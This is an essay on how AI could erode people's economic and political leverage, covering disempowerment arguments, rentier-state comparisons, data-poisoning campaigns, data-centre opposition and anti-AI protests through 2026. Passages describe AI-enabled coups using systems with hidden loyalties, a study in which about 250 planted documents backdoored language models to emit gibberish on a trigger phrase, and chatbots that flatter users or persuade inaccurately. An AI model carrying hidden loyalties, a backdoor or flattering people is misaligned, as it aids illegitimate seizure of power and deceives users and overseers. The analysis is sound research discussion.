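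The argument depends heavily on how far AI can replace people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete in almost every kind of mental work, including the work that displaced people would move to. American payroll data to June 2026 show no displacement on that scale, but the argument is about what would follow if it happened. If people keep an advantage over AI in even a few kinds of essential work, those who do that work keep their leverage, and the conclusion is much weaker.

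In culture, people have a similar protection because ideas need human followers. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. If AI systems write, spread and even consume much of the material in circulation, a harmful ideology could survive after ruining the people who held it.

A government can tax AI companies, and voters can insist that it does, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments and voters. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both legislation and attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

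The tobacco example is weaker evidence than it seems, because if influence can travel in either direction, gains can spread as well as losses. For example, public anger can produce a law that protects jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to spread because companies, politicians and consumers all have immediate reasons to use more AI. That could change wherever using less AI wins votes or customers.

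### Why people might not stop it

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might fail to notice and coordinate, one of which is prosperity. In a simplified projection inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. On that path, workers would have the least reason to strike while a strike could still succeed.

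People may also not realise what they are losing, since elections would continue and few people see being needed as a protection. Those who did notice would face opponents with growing resources. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, and governments could use AI to influence what people read and believe, making it harder to organise. A country that limited AI alone might fall behind the others, and the most powerful economies could then be those whose people had the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment, although they believe it is still possible to intervene.

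These reasons explain why resistance might fail, but they aren't evidence that it will. Polls of low-paid American workers show that many people have already noticed the economic part of the problem. The loss of political influence is harder to see, and a movement against job losses could succeed without doing anything about that loss of influence.

### Wealth that does not depend on workers

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how economic power might become concentrated. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, deliberately explores a worst case rather than the most likely one. In this scenario, governments afraid of falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and help finance them. The companies use this cheap capital to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and software firms. Their customers dismiss staff and reorganise around AI. The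 AI companies can then raise prices, because the customers have no one else left to do the work.

Leverage would then have passed from workers to AI companies. A company that supplied much of a country's mental labour could withdraw it, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

This scenario requires AI to remain expensive to develop. Carvalho accepts that cheap, freely available models, such as the one the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, would make the scenario less likely. But he thinks another danger would remain even if anyone could run an advanced model at home, because the owners of capital would no longer need workers. European elites conceded welfare and political rights partly because unrest disrupted production. Carvalho imagines a rich family converting its car factory to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and look after its land. The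 family hardly buys or sells anything, so the state has little to tax.

No existing business is nearly that self-sufficient. A family that became so would still need someone or something to defend its land and robots.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of online essays, they argue that a government with oil money has little financial reason to build schools, because educating people does not add to its revenue. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in the same position. They expect AI to have a stronger effect because, unlike oil, it would not run out and could also replace officials and soldiers.

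But oil-rich states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to credible threats of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in Dhofar province, and public services expanded rapidly under his rule.

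Oman is therefore evidence that popular pressure can win concessions from a ruler who does not need his subjects' taxes. Drago and Laine nevertheless warn against relying on such pressure, because the ruler still has no financial interest in his people's welfare and can return to repression later. A government with advanced AI could also detect most threats early and defeat an armed uprising with drones. Oman's welfare state long outlasted the rebellion, which casts some doubt on the fear of a return to repression. The point about surveillance and drones is harder to answer, because no oil state has had such technology.

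Drago and Laine put more faith in democracy. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its public investment fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

Drago and Laine suggest treating changes in where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But Norway is a democracy, which suggests that revenue sources alone are a poor guide to how a government treats its people. Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and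 found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers need obedience as well as money, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this need restrains them. A government that badly mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks a mutiny, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

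*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could use advanced AI to stage a coup without the soldiers and civil servants on whom even dictators now depend. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects would be best placed to do this, and they might succeed even in an established democracy. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only that leader. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that a government or army used. A few people could also keep exclusive access to AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking.

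A coup of this kind would be sudden, unlike gradual disempowerment, but it would exploit the loss of the same safeguard. That loss would also weaken nonviolent movements. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, soldiers or police stopped obeying on a large scale in about half of successful nonviolent campaigns. The rest succeeded without this, so mass protest might still work. But strikes and many other methods also work only if the government needs the people who use them.

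Machines would still need people to build, repair and supply them, at least at first, and those people could refuse. But a ruler could watch or bribe a few hundred engineers much more easily than 100,000 soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to check AI systems for hidden loyalties and train them not to assist coups. A robot that refused unlawful orders would preserve part of the safeguard that soldiers provide when they can refuse, though people would have to decide beforehand which orders it should refuse and who could change its instructions.

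### When revolt stops paying

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people gain from revolting when the rich receive a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy. This condition shows how people could become angrier and less dangerous at the same time. The table applies it to an economy with an income of $100 billion a year.

| Share of income the rich receive | Share of the economy a revolt destroys | Majority's income now | Majority's income after revolt | Gain or loss |
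|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | $40 billion | $50 billion | +$10 billion |
| 80% | 50% | $20 billion | $50 billion | +$30 billion |
| 80% | 90% | $20 billion | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
| 80% | 30% | $20 billion | $70 billion | +$50 billion |

If the share of the rich rises from 60% to 80% and nothing else changes, the majority's gain from revolt triples, and the rich would have to give up $30 billion a year to remove the incentive. But if automated policing also makes the conflict destroy 90% of the economy, the majority would lose half its income by revolting. The rich would then not need to concede anything, even though the ratio of their share to the majority's had more than doubled.

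A fully automated economy might also survive a revolution fairly well, because production would not depend on people returning to their jobs. If only 30% of the economy were lost, people would have more to gain from revolt than ever before.

Automated policing may matter more by making revolts fail, a possibility the model excludes. Suppose that a successful revolt halves a $100 billion economy and gives the majority the remaining $50 billion, while a failed revolt leaves them with nothing. If the rich receive 80% of income, the majority already has $20 billion, so it gains on average from revolting only if the chance of success is above 40%. A state that could identify organisers before they acted might keep the chance well below that.

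Economic growth would not change these comparisons. If the economy grew tenfold, the majority's 20% would be worth $200 billion a year, five times the $40 billion at the start. Optimists about AI can fairly reply that many people would welcome that, and that in such a rich economy even slightly generous owners could keep everyone comfortable. But the majority would have no way to make the owners do so.

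### Jedlička's reply

In August 2026 Jedlička replied that scenarios like this treat people as onlookers. Every process in them makes the loss worse, although societies also react in ways that slow or reverse a trend. For example, layoffs may cause anger, which may lead to a law that makes layoffs harder. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that an AI-equipped security force would stop any revolution, without examining how the conflict might develop.

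This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, and explain why they expect each to become less effective. But they say little about what people would do while this happens. Jedlička expects people whose living depends on AI, such as employees of AI companies and the firms that build their infrastructure, to form one camp, and people who have lost jobs or control over their lives to form an opposing one. The conflict could therefore produce a large popular movement in favour of AI as well as one against it.

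He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union's labour protections might reduce the harm from job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could control both the technology and public discussion of it. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that competition would eventually force cautious countries to follow the others, but they have not shown how quickly that would happen.

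Jedlička's main proposal is that a social upheaval could come before the technology that people fear. He calls this a "social singularity", after the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI begins to advance explosively. If enough people believe that this point is near, their reaction could redirect or stop AI and so keep the prediction from coming true.

The Luddites and the farm labourers of 1830 rebelled while employers still needed workers and the state still needed soldiers. Their revolts show that people resist machines that threaten them, which is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument. No society has yet existed in which employers and the state no longer needed people, so these revolts cannot show that people could still resist in one.

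Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly erupted, as happened in past revolutions. But the Iranian revolution is a warning against waiting for such a moment, because it succeeded partly when people the state needed stopped serving it. Striking oil workers stopped most of the country's oil production, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. If machines had pumped the oil and patrolled the streets, the same crowds might have achieved much less.

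Early revolt therefore makes up for a later loss of leverage only if it wins something that lasts. A pay rise would not last, since employers could stop paying it once they no longer needed the workers. Shares in automated firms, or a law that kept humans in command of the police and army, might last longer. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would accept disempowerment without resisting, but much weaker reasons to think that they would win, and he accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades.

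### What could outlast labour

In the personal essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti argues that a group has political power only if it can either fight or withhold vital work, and if its members can coordinate. Medieval peasants grew the food but were too scattered and illiterate to exploit this. Borretti fears that people in an automated economy would have the opposite problem. They might all have jobs and be in constant contact, but if podcasters, personal chefs and fitness instructors went on strike, nothing essential would stop.

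Some of the jobs that may survive automation are hard to do without. Borretti takes his examples from a longer list by the economist Alex Imas, which also includes nurses and childcare workers, whose absence people would notice within hours. Borretti admits that his theory is hard to disprove. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet French democracy has survived. His explanation is that lorry drivers and dockers can still paralyse the country on everyone else's behalf, so the theory could be properly tested only after AI had replaced them too.

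**Votes** would let a majority without jobs tax automated firms and decide how to spend the money. The record of oil states suggests that a strong democracy can survive its government gaining a new source of income, but those states all still relied on human officials. Votes have force only if officials carry out what voters decide. Kulveit and colleagues add that more direct democracy would not solve the problem by itself, because anyone who could use AI to change public opinion would then have more influence over the state.

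Income from assets could replace some lost wages. At a 3% annual return, Norway's sovereign wealth fund would yield about $9,000 a year for each citizen. But most people own little, and wealth does not guarantee continued influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, so the example is better support for a fear of relative decline than for a fear of poverty. Shareholders also depend on courts to enforce their claims, and a state that did not need its citizens might stop enforcing them.

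Land and electricity are harder to replace than workers, because AI systems need buildings, power and cooling wherever they run. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever in an automated economy. Communities that controlled a site or a power supply could therefore demand something in return for its use. Their leverage is greatest before construction, when a delay can still cost the developer money. Afterwards they would have to cut off a working facility, which a government might treat as sabotage.

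Consumer refusal seems powerful at present, since household spending accounts for around 70% of the American economy. Employers also have a free-rider problem. Companies collectively need customers with wages to spend, but each one gains the full saving from dismissing its own staff, while the lost spending is spread over all the others. Drago and Laine suggest that much of the economy could eventually consist of companies and rich owners trading with one another, in which case a boycott would hurt only the firms that still sold to the public.

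### Coordinated use of data

People also supply the data that many AI systems learn from, and they can work together to change it. Couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash tried something similar in their #DeclineNow campaign. They refused badly paid orders because the app would offer each one again at slightly higher pay.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out when such tactics should succeed. They found that a very small share of users can strongly influence a learning system by altering their data according to a shared plan. In one experiment with CVs from a freelancing platform, the group added a signal that was rare elsewhere, and the system learned to associate it with the result the group wanted. A common signal would need a larger group, because everyone else's data would contradict it.

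Later tests have mostly supported the claim that small groups can matter. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who added a little-known artist's song at chosen places in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song recommended many times more often than songs that appeared equally often in the data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 documents planted in the training data could make language models of quite different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. This was a security test rather than a protest, but it suggests that a group does not have to grow in proportion to the model it wants to affect.

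Poor coordination and non-participants can both weaken such campaigns. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled the DoorDash campaign and found that it raised couriers' average pay, but that participants benefited only if there were not too many spare couriers. Otherwise, non-participants picked up the orders that participants refused. Free riders and surplus labour can therefore undermine data campaigns, as they can strikes.

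Changing what an algorithm does is different from winning a concession. Fans can promote a song without the streaming company's agreement, but workers who want severance pay need their employer to agree. A developer can filter out suspicious data, buy more from elsewhere or use a copy made before the campaign began. Organised sabotage may also be illegal, and it could harm people who rely on the system. Jedlička mentions a 2026 attempt to hold back advanced AI by poisoning its training data, but does not report that it slowed any developer. Coordinating the data that users provide seems most useful against platforms that must keep learning from them, and would become ineffective if the platforms no longer needed to.

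### AI in the hands of organisers and their opponents

All these forms of leverage require people to coordinate, and AI may make that easier or harder. The clearest evidence that it makes coordination harder concerns surveillance. According to Carvalho, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the technology reduced later protests. They also found that China exports it to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

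Their findings concern local unrest and do not show that surveillance can prevent a national movement. In November 2022 crowds in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid controls despite the cameras, and the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. Afterwards, police used phone data and cameras to find participants, which may have discouraged them from protesting again.

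AI can also be very effective in campaigns. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A poorly funded tenants' group could in principle use such a system to raise money it could never raise by knocking on doors, but the company it opposed could use one too, with a much larger budget for reaching people. The study is a preprint, and giving money in an experiment is easier than going on strike. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, in *Science* in 2025, found that methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate, which is a particular danger for a movement that depends on trust.

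Movements have begun to experiment with AI. In *AI for Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026) report on a workshop of organisers, researchers and technologists held at Harvard in December 2025. Belarusian activists had used a chatbot as a fake election candidate to protest against limits on the opposition, and Venezuelans had used AI newsreaders to report on the crackdown of 2024. Organisers can also use AI to summarise what canvassers hear, rehearse a government's likely responses or remind supporters to turn up. Some organisers were surprised that people responded warmly to messages they knew came from a chatbot.

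Most participants thought movements had to accept AI because their opponents were already using it. However, they worried that it would weaken the personal relationships on which movements depend. Newcomers often learn to organise by doing routine jobs such as keeping lists and drafting messages, so a group that automated these jobs might later lack experienced people. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could endanger activists who ask one whether a risky plan is sound. Social media is a precedent, since it helped activists reach millions of strangers quickly but may have drawn effort away from the local organising that keeps a movement going.

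A movement that wants to restrain AI companies may have to buy these tools from them. The provider could raise the price, withdraw access or hand over records to the authorities. Chenoweth warned after an earlier workshop that the makers of AI tools and the movements using them might have very different aims. Participants in the later workshop wanted movements to own or control their AI systems as far as possible, but many groups lack the money and technical skill to do so.

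Little evidence exists yet on whether these tools help movements win. Chenoweth and colleagues planned a rigorous evaluation of the most promising ones for the autumn and winter of 2026. Until such studies are published, organisers choosing tools have to rely largely on one another's anecdotes and vendors' claims.

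## Data-centre campaigns and street protest, 2023 to 2026

In 2024 residents of Peculiar, a small city south of Kansas City, Missouri, stopped a proposed $1.5 billion data centre. The developer, Diode Ventures, needed the city's permission to build it. A group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar objected to the look of the buildings, the noise and the likely effect on house prices. In August the Board of Aldermen, the city's elected council, sent the plan back to the planning commission. On 3 October the commission announced that it would remove data centres from the city's zoning ordinance, which sets out what owners may build on their land. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a survey of such disputes up to March 2025, counts the project as blocked.

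Data centres house the computers that train and run AI models. People who live near a proposed site can often block it, which gives them leverage that most office workers lack. Since 2023, other protesters have marched, fasted and walked out of classes to demand a halt to AI development. They are asking for much more than the residents are, and AI companies do not need their permission to continue.

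### How a town can refuse

Residents' power depends on how the local authority has zoned the land. If the zoning does not allow a data centre, the developer must apply for rezoning or a special permit. Officials then publish a notice and hold hearings, usually before an advisory planning commission and then before an elected council that decides. In July 2024 the zoning commission in Fort Worth, Texas, narrowly voted against a $750 million campus, but the city council approved the zoning two months later.

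Where the rules allow data centres "by right", officials check only that the plans comply, and residents have much less to contest. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, had ended by-right approval by May 2025, according to Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy that sells services to the industry. Developers can use by-right land to avoid a dispute. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan near Richmond, Virginia, after complaints about noise and appearance. Three months later it announced a smaller building, which needed no rezoning, on part of the same property.

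An approved data centre may still need a substation and new power lines. Neighbours near Alexandria, Virginia, failed to stop a $165 million project at the county board in September 2024, so they turned to the power lines, which needed a state regulator's approval.

Residents can also vote out officials who approve a project. In 2023 more than 500 people came to a council meeting in Warrenton, Virginia, about a data centre Amazon wanted to build, and nearly 130 spoke against it. The town's staff approved the site plan in April 2024 with 27 conditions. After that November's election, every council member who had supported the project had lost their seat. Meanwhile, a local group, Citizens for Fauquier County, was suing over the permit and over emails the town had withheld. A court ordered a delay of at least a year, so in March 2025 Amazon could not carry out its approved plan.

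Voters in other towns have also removed officials who supported data centres. In 2023 voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In April 2026 voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had backed a $6 billion project, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. A few hundred votes can decide a council seat in a small town, so a group too small to influence a national election can still take over a council.

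Data centres are sometimes built despite a town's refusal. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). Developers have also started to sue over local restrictions and have won some cases, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg (2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*) that he expects more disputes to end up in court. That would seldom favour residents, who usually have less money for lawyers.

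### Who objects, and to what

By 2026 most Americans did not want a data centre near them. Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports that 71% told Gallup in March that they would oppose one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. In August a poll for Heatmap Pro, the paid data service of the climate and energy publication Heatmap, found that three-quarters of registered voters opposed a local data centre. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports a 33-point swing against data centres in a year.

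A third poll found less opposition, largely because it offered a middle answer, which Gallup had not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adult citizens were opposed in June and July 2026, 14% were in favour and 25% were neither. The change within the Annenberg survey is more informative than the gap between the polls, since opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months while people's views of AI hardly changed.

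Opponents come from both parties. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local data centres, and Gallup found Democrats more likely to be strongly opposed. Yet in the districts that Data Center Watch studied up to March 2025, 55% of the politicians who had spoken out against a large project were Republicans. Large projects tend to be in Republican states, so this figure reflects where developers build more than which party objects more. Republican politicians complained mostly about tax breaks and strain on the electricity grid, and Democrats about the environment.

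Few opponents of data centres are mainly protesting against AI. When Gallup asked them why they were opposed, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher bills. Concern about AI itself made up most of the remaining answers. Annenberg found that heavy AI users were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre as people who never used AI.

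Developers can meet many of these objections by spending more money. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, and a state can make developers pay more of that increase. South Dakota passed two laws in 2026 that impose new infrastructure requirements on large data centres, according to Data Center Watch. A developer that pays for its own power supply and builds further from houses may satisfy many of its opponents without slowing the training of AI models.

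Supporters have a reasonable economic case. Of the people who told Gallup they would welcome a local data centre, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. President Trump has accused communities that refuse data centres of choosing poverty over "tremendous amounts of money", according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. The tax income can be large, as it is in Loudoun County, though most of the jobs end when construction does. If a town refuses and the developer builds elsewhere on the same grid, the town's neighbours may pay more for electricity without getting any of the revenue.

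Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that national groups opposing data centres receive money from Chinese entities. Experts told Rogelberg that there was little evidence for this and that the opposition was home-grown. Data Center Watch found 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. In some places people organised in response to a rumour, before any developer had filed a plan.

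### What the trackers count

Most claims about the success of these campaigns go back to a few organisations, which count different things. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a company that does research for AI firms, according to Exponent. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports and Heatmap Pro charges for its data, so both stand to gain if the political risk to data centres looks large, although they work from local news and public records that others can check.

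Data Center Watch combines blocked and delayed projects in its totals. It calls a project blocked when the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and delayed when opposition has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. It counts a delayed project's whole value, however short the delay. A data centre in Santa Clara, California, is on its first list because the city approved it five months late.

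Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* called the first quarter of that year the worst on record for developers. The number of blocked or delayed projects fell from 75 to 45 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap Pro, which counts only cancellations, found that the pace picked up again over the summer. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) both report its data. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that a third tracker, Relae, found 16 projects had stopped between July and September, twice as many as in the previous quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives their value as $64 billion, apparently from the same count.

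| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
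| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled after opposition | 25 | Not given | Gizmodo |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled after opposition | Not given | $260 billion | Random Lengths News |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | Johnson; McLaren |

About half of Heatmap Pro's $260 billion dates from July to September, so its figure for that quarter is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to spend. The trackers agree that refusals have become much more common since 2024, but the dollar amounts could be off by a factor of two or more.

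Opposition is also seldom the only reason a project stops. Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Data Center Watch warns that grid connections, regulation and market conditions also contribute to cancellations. Cancellations have risen partly because more projects are being proposed, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*.

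Exponent goes further and says that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects on the first list, and that the developers had withdrawn these projects and applied again nearby. The list does not support this, because it describes local objections to every blocked project, including the one whose developer moved to another site.

### Whether a blocked site slows AI

That project belonged to Tract, which in May 2024 withdrew a $14 billion plan for land in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents pressed the authorities not to rezone it. In August, with the mayor's support, Tract announced a similar project elsewhere in Buckeye, near the airport. Data Center Watch counts the second plan as a separate project, so it still lists the first as blocked. The $14 billion plan makes up nearly four-fifths of the $18 billion of blocked investment in the first report.

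Developers who abandon one site can meet opposition at the next. Provident Realty Advisors dropped a $1.3 billion project in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024 and spent the summer seeking approval in neighbouring Burns Harbor. Residents there objected too, and in October the company withdrew its application to revise it. Finding a site takes longer as more places refuse. By August 2026 more than 530 American counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres.

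The overall effect on AI still looks modest. The 25 projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, more than 20 times as much. In January 2026 opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres, and about 40% of projects that met sustained opposition were cancelled. If that rate applied to all 99, about 5% of the planned data centres would be cancelled.

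The share must have grown since, because by October about half of contested projects were being cancelled and around $1 trillion of investment faced opposition. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Spending on a cancelled project would have been spread over years, and the project might never have gone ahead anyway, so the $260 billion of cancellations should not be subtracted from that sum. Developers often pursue several sites for a single data centre.

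Electricity may be holding AI back more than protest is. Denning (2026) writes in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, a Bloomberg opinion column, that perhaps half of the data centres due to open in 2026 will be late, with trouble getting power a big reason and local resistance another. If only a few places have spare power, a refusal in one of them sets a developer back far more than a refusal in a county with many similar ones nearby.

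A statewide ban is harder for developers to avoid than one town's refusal. *Q1 2026* counts moratorium proposals in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 2027, but it did not become law. New York's legislature then passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres, and by the summer the state had put a moratorium into effect.

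Texas also paused permits in August 2026. Public hostility may have made the pause easier for politicians to support, but there is no good evidence that it caused the pause. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists a Texas audit of data-centre projects among measures that give officials time to write rules, in this case about electricity. Texas has its own reasons to worry about enormous new electricity customers, since its grid failed during a winter storm in 2021. Heatmap excludes some of the projects stalled in Texas and New York from its total of cancellations.

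### Protest against AI itself

The street movement for a pause in AI development began in 2023 with very small demonstrations. PauseAI, a campaign group founded that year in the Netherlands, rarely drew more than a few dozen people. Its American branch wants to halt "the development of the most dangerous AI systems" until their builders can prove them safe.

In 2025 a few campaigners went on hunger strike. Michael Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office to press its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to ending the race among AI companies. The fast attracted attention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, but Trazzi was still making the same demand a year later.

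A hunger strike works by shaming the other side or by winning the sympathy of people the other side needs. Hassabis could reply, as other AI executives do, that a company that stopped alone would give its rivals the lead. Trazzi accepts much of that argument. He says the race is more to blame than evil companies, so he now asks all the companies to stop together.

Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, which marched on the companies' offices in San Francisco in March and July 2026. Over 200 people joined the July march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle. The marchers included students, longtime residents and people who work in the industry. The group wants an international agreement that includes China to stop training larger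 and more capable models. Under this agreement, people could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to safety work and narrower applications.

One of the marchers was Hunter Glenn, a copywriter who lost his job soon after his employer began to use AI. The company never told him that AI had replaced him, but he got that impression. He told the Los Angeles Times that he worried more about the threat to civilisation than about jobs. In the same month, Google employees rallied at the company's headquarters in Mountain View for protection against layoffs. More than 4,500 employees signed a petition for terms that Google could grant on its own, such as guaranteed severance.

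The largest attempt at a national protest came on Tuesday 20 October 2026, when the group Irreplaceable organised a walkout to "freeze AI". The group wanted new development to stop until the public had more say over the technology, a share in its economic benefits and stronger safety protections. Before the walkout, WTXL, a Florida television station, reported that organisers expected people to take part in more than 50 places. Neither the organisers nor the press appear to have published a national turnout figure.

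Local reports suggest that people raised different complaints that day. At Florida A&M University, students with the racial-justice group Dream Defenders talked about police-style surveillance and software that rejects job applicants before a recruiter sees them. Denver7 found students at a Colorado mining college worried about the climate, cheating in exams and whether anyone would still hire programmers. In Denver, demonstrators outside the Public Utilities Commission demanded a statewide moratorium and rules on data centres. In Boston, students and other protesters went to the State House, where the president of the state teachers' union called for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News (2026).

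No government or company had agreed to a freeze by the end of November. Irreplaceable's website quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote on 12 September that the industry must improve AI more slowly. He wrote this more than five weeks before the walkout, so he cannot have been responding to it, but his statement gave the organisers an unusual target, one who had publicly conceded part of their argument. Theorists of political opportunity would count such a split among powerful people as a reason to act.

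A student walkout puts little direct pressure on AI companies, because they lose nothing when students miss lectures. A walkout by engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic would put more pressure on them. The organisers take the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as their model. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink".

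That account is generous to the freeze campaign. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze, though they agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue over how much the protesters contributed to that agreement, compared with President Reagan's own views and Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival. The campaign also spent years winning local referendums before and after the march, and it asked for a halt that each government could use satellites to verify. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what model is being trained inside it.

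*Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in the spring of 2026, reported violence as well as political action against data centres. No study appears to have measured how the violence affected public support. Opposition to local data centres rose between the Annenberg surveys of March and July, so the violence evidently did not turn most people in favour of them. But the surveys measured opinion of data centres, not of the people campaigning against them, and a voter could come to dislike data centres more while trusting their opponents less. Research on the American protests of the 1960s gives campaigners good reason to fear that violence would help the other side in a national election.

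### Why worry rarely becomes protest

In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% of Americans thought AI would harm the country over the next ten years, and 18% thought it would help. Asked about 13 areas of life, they expected a clear benefit only in medical research. The share expecting harm exceeded the share expecting benefit by 46 percentage points for jobs and 63 for privacy. Two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who used AI often were less pessimistic, but 29% of them still expected harm.

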